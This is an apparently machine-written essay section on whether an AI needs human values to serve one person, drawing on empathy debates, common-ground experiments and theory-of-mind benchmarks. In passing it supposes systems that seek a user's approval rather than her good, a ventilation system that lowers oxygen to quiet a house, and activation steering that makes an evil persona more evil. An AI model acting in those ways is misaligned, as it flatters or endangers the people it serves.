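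In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky supports the second step by arguing that a brain is far too complicated for people to understand from the outside. He says they can predict each other only by making their own brains imitate the other person's, which he calls empathic inference. This is a stronger claim than Goldman's, because Goldman thought people also rely partly on theory. Yudkowsky accepts that the method fails for minds with different emotions. For example, an alien with no sense of humour could watch a Marx Brothers film and not understand why anyone would want to watch it.

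A few months later, in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky denied that machines have to read minds the way people do. If they did, the second step would be well supported. A person can't rewire her brain to match whoever she is thinking about, but a computer program can model someone separately from its own goals. He also distinguished empathy, which is using one's own brain to predict another's, from sympathy, which is being happy or hurt when the other person is. A machine whose only goal was paperclips could learn which actions make people well disposed to it without either.

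So the argument fails at the second step, according to the writer who did most to support it. A machine might represent human values without having a human mind, but that leaves open how it would come to represent them and whether representing them would be enough.

### Holding, representing or asking

A designer who wants a machine to do what the guest means could give it values like hers. The machine would then be reluctant to wake the child even if no one had asked it not to.

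A second possibility is that the system only has to represent her values. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly say what they want, complain about what they got, and explain why they were careful on the stairs. This writing may supply much of what a host knows from being a person.

De Font-Reaulx supports this view, since he thinks an observer can infer unknown values from known ones. He contrasts this with the statistics that a music service such as Spotify uses, which work well when many similar listeners have already heard a song, but badly for something personal and not at all for something that has never happened before. More capable systems will meet more such cases. But he also assumes that the system's goal is to satisfy the values it has represented. A system that represents everything the guest cares about still needs a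 reason to act on it. It then needs to hold only one commitment, that this person should get what she wants, rather than the whole of human morality.

A third option is for the system to know less and ask more. This worked for the two hosts who started with opposite guesses about the window, but it works less well when the helper lacks the background that makes an answer informative. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes children who showed someone a toy on which only 3 of 20 buttons played music. If the learner knew that only a few buttons worked, the children pressed just those three. If the learner knew nothing about the toy, they pressed all twenty, because someone who saw three working buttons might assume that the rest worked too. What people leave out depends on what they think the listener already knows. Gweon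 and colleagues point out that people rely on shared concepts and ways of generalising when they communicate, and that machines don't start with these. A guest who answers "yes" to "Shut it?" doesn't add "without waking anyone", because a person wouldn't need to be told.

The three possibilities are hard to tell apart using familiar requests. But suppose the guest asks a new kind of ventilation system to keep the air pleasant and the house quiet all night. The system can change the air in ways no host could, such as by lowering the oxygen until everyone is too drowsy to make noise.

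| What the system needs | Shutting a window | Managing the air overnight |
|---|---|---|
| To hold similar values | It shuts the window quietly, even if nobody would hear a bang | It rejects the low-oxygen plan as a person would, but may go wrong where this guest's values differ from its own |
| Only to represent them | It shuts the window quietly, as long as it is trying to do what she wants | It rejects the plan if it can infer her view from her wish to stay healthy, and if it still wants to please her |
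| To know less and ask more | It asks about details that a person would take for granted | It asks before doing anything unusual, but only if it recognises that the oxygen is worth asking about |

Good behaviour on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence for any of the three. Behaviour on unfamiliar requests would be better evidence. Distinguishing a system that holds the guest's values from one that only wants her approval would require a request that nobody could check afterwards.

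### Whether modelling people leads to caring about them

A system that represents people very well might come to care about them as a result. If so, the second possibility would become close to the first without much extra work.

Kaj Sotala argues for a version of this in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). He starts from the fact that people have to simulate each other even when they dislike each other. Two people carrying a table will normally take the ends that make their combined walk shortest. If one is a despot and the other his servant, the servant takes the longer walk, which requires him to work out what the despot wants.

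In Sotala's view, caring adds just one component, which makes it pleasant in itself to think of the other person getting what she wants. A friend of his collects ball-jointed dolls. He doesn't care about the dolls, but he is happy when he hears that she has a new one, and if she lost interest in them he would want to know, so that he could please her in some other way. He represents the value she puts on dolls without sharing it. His own wish is the more general one that she have what matters to her, the same commitment de Font-Reaulx assumed.

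Sotala infers that an AI able to understand what people want already has most of what it needs to care about them, so the rest may be fairly easy to add. One of his doubts is that people seem to simulate each other by relying on the similarity of their brains, whereas language models work very differently, though he thinks they still simulate people decently. He also worries that developers could tie a system to the preferences of one person or a small group, and that it would then care about nobody else. Such a system might serve those people well but be a disaster for everyone else.

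In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Steven Byrnes argues that caring about others does not arise by default. He is responding to a 2023 argument by Beren Millidge, not to Sotala's. Millidge proposed that a brain learns to predict how rewarding a situation will be, and that it makes similar predictions for similar situations. Seeing somebody else being hugged resembles being hugged, so it should also feel somewhat good.

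Byrnes replies that tofu and feta look alike too, but an adult who likes one and dislikes the other doesn't stay confused about them, because each bite corrects the prediction. In the same way, someone watching Ahmed eat tofu doesn't taste it or feel full, so any spillover would soon disappear. A baby might enjoy someone else's hug for a moment, but she would learn that she doesn't feel it herself.

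Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other by default, but denies that this makes them care about each other. He points out that someone can be very good at imagining another person's perspective and use that skill to capture and torture her. One of his readers gave the milder example of a strategy game player who comes from behind, accurately imagines his opponent's dismay, and enjoys it.

Sotala and Byrnes are closer than they seem, because both think that caring requires more than modelling another person's goals. Sotala thinks the extra component is simple, while Byrnes expects it to depend on specific mechanisms that evolved in the brain. Byrnes seems right that modelling alone is not enough, since swindlers and chess players model other people's goals without wanting to help them. But that doesn't refute Sotala, because developers deliberately train their systems to be helpful rather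 than relying on what happens by default. The harder problem for Sotala is that training might make a system want the user's approval, when the developers intended it to want her to get what she wants. The two motives can lead to the same behaviour, as they did all evening for the host who cared about the child and the host who wanted to be liked.

Researchers can look inside a model for evidence they couldn't get from either host. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for evaluative representations, which are internal states that reflect how favourable something is to the model in its current role, rather than what the thing is. The researchers recorded which tasks models chose and worked out how strongly they preferred each. They then altered the corresponding internal activity while a model read about the tasks, which had a large effect on the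 task it completed. If the test of a preference is whether it affects what the model does, this is closer to having a preference than to listing one.

However, when the model was playing an evil character, a push in the favourable direction made it more evil. The internal signal apparently reinforces whatever role the model is playing. A language model might therefore hold a user's values only while it plays a helpful assistant, which is not what people usually mean by having values.

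### Language without a shared past

Tomasello's work suggests a different worry, that the missing element is the ability to do things with someone, rather than values or caring. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he proposes that the mental organisation behind action became more complex in stages along the evolutionary line to humans, and that humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. He thinks AI researchers could learn from this history.

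On his account, language emerged late, in creatures that already pursued goals and had begun to pursue them together, whereas developers of language models started with language and added the pursuit of goals afterwards. If language depends on a background of joint activity, a model could produce fluent sentences and still fail to understand what a partner means by a short one, as the chimpanzees failed to understand why someone was pointing at a bucket.

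An engineer can answer that evolution's order need not be the only one. Gweon and colleagues regard human social learning as an obvious starting point for machines that work with people, because it is the best example anyone has. But they don't think machines must copy it fully, and they note that communication between people is far from perfect. Tomasello's own earlier experiments also suggest a more modest requirement. The infants who understood why an adult was pointing at a toy were those who had just tidied up with him. A machine partner would need at least to keep track of what it and a particular person had done together, and to use that to interpret the person's brief remarks. Researchers have begun to test this directly.

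### Twelve baskets

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tangram experiment for people and AI models. The director described pictures of twelve baskets in a text chat to the matcher, who had a few extra baskets to rule out. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that can read images as well as text. The researchers switched off its extended reasoning so it would reply quickly, and gave it the full chat history.

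The study produced 356 dialogues from 89 pairs. Every possible combination of people and models took part.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Up 4 points | Fewest, and about 75 fewer each round |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | Down 5 points | About three times as many as two people at first, with no decline |
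| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | Down 15 points | About twice as many as two people at first, with no reliable decline |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No reliable change | Most of all, with only a slight decline |

Human pairs began less accurately than pairs of copies of the model but finished at over 90 per cent accuracy, while the model pairs fell to 77 per cent. Only the human pairs became both more accurate and quicker. One human pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, and another called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

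The models treated each round almost as if it were the first. AI matchers often repeated a whole description and asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt, and sometimes still chose the wrong basket. In one chat, a human director picked up the AI's phrase about a rabbit basket's little feet and kept using it. By the last round he needed only "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the AI's reply mentioned the red eyes again. People who had worked with the AI rated its adaptability 2.7 out of 5 on average, compared with nearly 4.7 for human partners. Some human matchers asked the AI director questions at first but then gave up.

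Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". The effort figures support this better than the accuracy figures, because accuracy fell partly when AI directors sometimes lost their place in the sequence and described the wrong basket. A person who misread the order would make the same kind of mistake even if she remembered everything she and her partner had agreed.

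The follow-up tests, in which the researchers ran each condition only once or twice, also weaken the conclusion somewhat. When GPT-5.2 could reason before answering, pairs of models scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round. Zeng and colleagues saw no common ground there either, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that begins at 92 or 100 per cent has little room to improve. The models did remain wordy. Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever was director. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as matcher, GPT-5.2 got 8 per cent right in the last round, and with the roles reversed the pair reached 63 per cent.

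Other studies that Zeng and colleagues describe suggest that models can form agreements of a kind. In a 2026 experiment by Cameron Jones and others, partners took turns describing tangrams over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had succeeded. Pairs of people improved, and so did pairs of models, but mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers had instructed the model to write short, humanlike descriptions. Yilun Hua and colleagues trained models to reuse and shorten their descriptions, which shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent in one test. So some of the failure is due to training. Two copies of one model also have an advantage that Ann and Bob lack, because each works the same way as its partner.

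Shorter descriptions would not prove that a model had common ground with its partner. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) warn that a model can repeat a partner's words simply because they are in its input, without any shared goal or plan. They built a test in which a person and an AI solve a puzzle together over several rounds of action and repair, so that success depends on what the partners do as well as how they talk. Their study with GPT-4.1, an older model, reproduced established findings about human collaboration but found clear differences when one partner was an AI.

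### Stories about what people think

A larger body of research gives models stories and asks what the characters believe, want or mean. The newest models are far from perfect on the harder versions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 that used several prompting methods and 1,800 questions about higher-order mindreading, which involves beliefs about other people's beliefs.

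| Method | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 59.4 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 45.6 |
| SimToM | 57.6 | 59.2 | 40.8 | 40.7 |
| HopTrace | 71.2 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |

SimToM, which draws on simulation theory, has the model first work out what a character knows and then answer from that character's point of view. This barely changed Claude Opus 5.5's score and greatly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's. That is slight evidence that a procedure resembling human perspective-taking doesn't necessarily help a machine, though telling people to take someone's perspective didn't make them more accurate either. HopTrace brought all four models to about the same level, so a model's score on such a test depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. The models might also have done better with extended thinking, which the main runs didn't request.

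Models score higher on other tests. In *OmniToM* (2026), which requires models to spell out what characters believe, GPT-5 scored between 73 and 91 on one set of measures, depending on the kind of story. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 55 and 75.

Critics have long asked whether models reason about minds in such tests or remember similar stories. Gweon and colleagues mention a debate over whether high-performing models are "great memorization machines". Maxi's chocolate is one of the most frequently described experiments in psychology, so a model that predicts he will look in the blue cupboard may be repeating an answer from its training data. New questions reduce this problem, but most of the tests are still about belief. Few people could follow the mirror version of the Roxy story, yet they can tell when someone wants the salt passed. A model could fail on beliefs about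 beliefs about beliefs and still be good at working out that a cold guest would like a blanket, or it could pass and be bad at this. The stories also contain all the information the model needs, whereas a partner in a conversation has to notice which of the things said an hour ago matters now.

### Whether language models project

If a model answered questions about people from its own preferences, it would be doing something that, according to the argument, only a human mind can do safely. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested this in two studies in *People will agree what I think* and found that popular language models show a false consensus effect. The style of the prompt made the effect stronger or weaker.

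The false consensus effect is hard to interpret in a language model. When researchers find it in a student, they can assume that her own preference influences her estimate of what others would choose. A model's "own" answer and its estimate of others' answers come from the same training text, so they may agree because both reflect what people commonly write. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds the questionnaires of Ross and colleagues, including the one about the sandwich board, for language models that stand in for the students. A model trained on descriptions of the original study could also reproduce its result without projecting anything.

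Persuasion tests suggest that a model's own reactions would be a poor guide to people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, a position and then an argument against it, and compared whether each model changed its mind with whether people had. The best model's agreement with people was less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. GLM-4.7 tended to keep its position when people had changed their minds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to change its position when people had not. The models agreed with each other much more than with people.

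This fits the second step of the argument, since a model that used itself as a stand-in for the guest would often be wrong. It doesn't show that the model can't represent her, because the researchers asked these models to respond in the first person. A system can answer one way for itself and still correctly predict that someone else would answer differently, as the host who liked cold rooms did when he shut the window.

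Models in groups can also give their own view too little weight. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed a policy that 80 per cent of them privately opposed, though many went along with it in public. Researchers then privately asked the opponents how many others were opposed. The average estimate was 66 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 42 per cent for Kimi K2.7. The agents evidently gave more weight to what others had said in public than to their own opposition. They might still have projected a little, but the researchers didn't collect supporters' estimates for comparison. Because the agents were judging each other, the result is only weak evidence of how they would judge people.

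The finding most relevant to serving one person comes from *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which reports that when language models answered survey questions as members of particular social groups, their answers varied much less than real people's. The models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a group, and larger models did not seem to do better. "Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases such as "they say".

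This error is closer to stereotyping than to projection, but it has a similar effect on the prior. In an invented example, three in four guests would want the window shut, but a model puts the share at 19 in 20. A guest then fans herself, which is eight times as likely if she wants more air than if she wants the window shut. A host with the right prior moves from odds of 3 to 1 that she wants it shut to odds of 3 to 8, or a 27 per cent chance. The model moves from 19 to 1 to 19 to 8, or 70 per cent, and shuts the window. The model has information about what people value and has detected her fanning, but its prior overstates how likely she is to want what most guests want.

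### Not knowing the value or losing track of the partner

A machine that slams the window and wakes the child may not have learned that people mind when someone wakes a sleeping child. Or it may have learned this but lost track of the host's remark to it at the door that the child was asleep.

The first is a failure to represent a value, and the argument at the start of this section is about failures of that kind. The second is a failure to use common ground, and neither more or better human values nor a sincere wish to help would correct it. The basket experiment tested only the second. Whether a basket had a narrow band under its rim didn't involve anyone's values, and GPT-5.2 could describe baskets very well, but it was bad at using what this partner had already accepted. The results therefore suggest that an AI could have human values and still serve one person badly, and they don't support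 the claim that it needs those values before it can serve her.

Story tests are mostly about beliefs, so they don't isolate the first kind of failure either. A better test would adapt the snack experiment to moral choices and measure how quickly a model dropped the typical answer when the person was unusual. To separate the two failures, researchers could state a fact about the situation early in the conversation and, in half the trials, repeat it just before the request. A model that did well only after the reminder would have the value but not the common ground.

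Asking could help with both, but the evidence on how models ask is mixed. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of chat logs in which Omar Shaikh and others found that language models took the initiative in grounding far less often than people did, and that early failures predicted later trouble. In the basket experiment, where the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to confirm when necessary, it asked constantly. Instructions can evidently make a model ask more, but making it ask about the right thing is harder, because that depends on identifying what is uncertain. A model that overestimates how alike the people in a group think will miss uncertainty it should ask about. Similarly, the listener who could see all three candles had no reason to ask which was meant.

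At present, people do most of the work of repairing misunderstandings with AI. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built with language models. Even in long exchanges that looked like partnership, the person usually had to work out what had gone wrong and supply the missing assumptions. Users may not always do this. According to Poelitz and colleagues, a 2016 study found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

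Some teams in the interviews had the system restate its assumptions or summarise the state of the task, much as the Lego builder held a block over the model and waited. If a household system announced that it was about to shut the window, and would do it gently because the child was asleep, the guest could tell it that she had wanted the curtain drawn, or that the child had woken up. If it announced only that it was about to shut the window, she would have to notice herself that it had left out the child. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often people would notice the omission.
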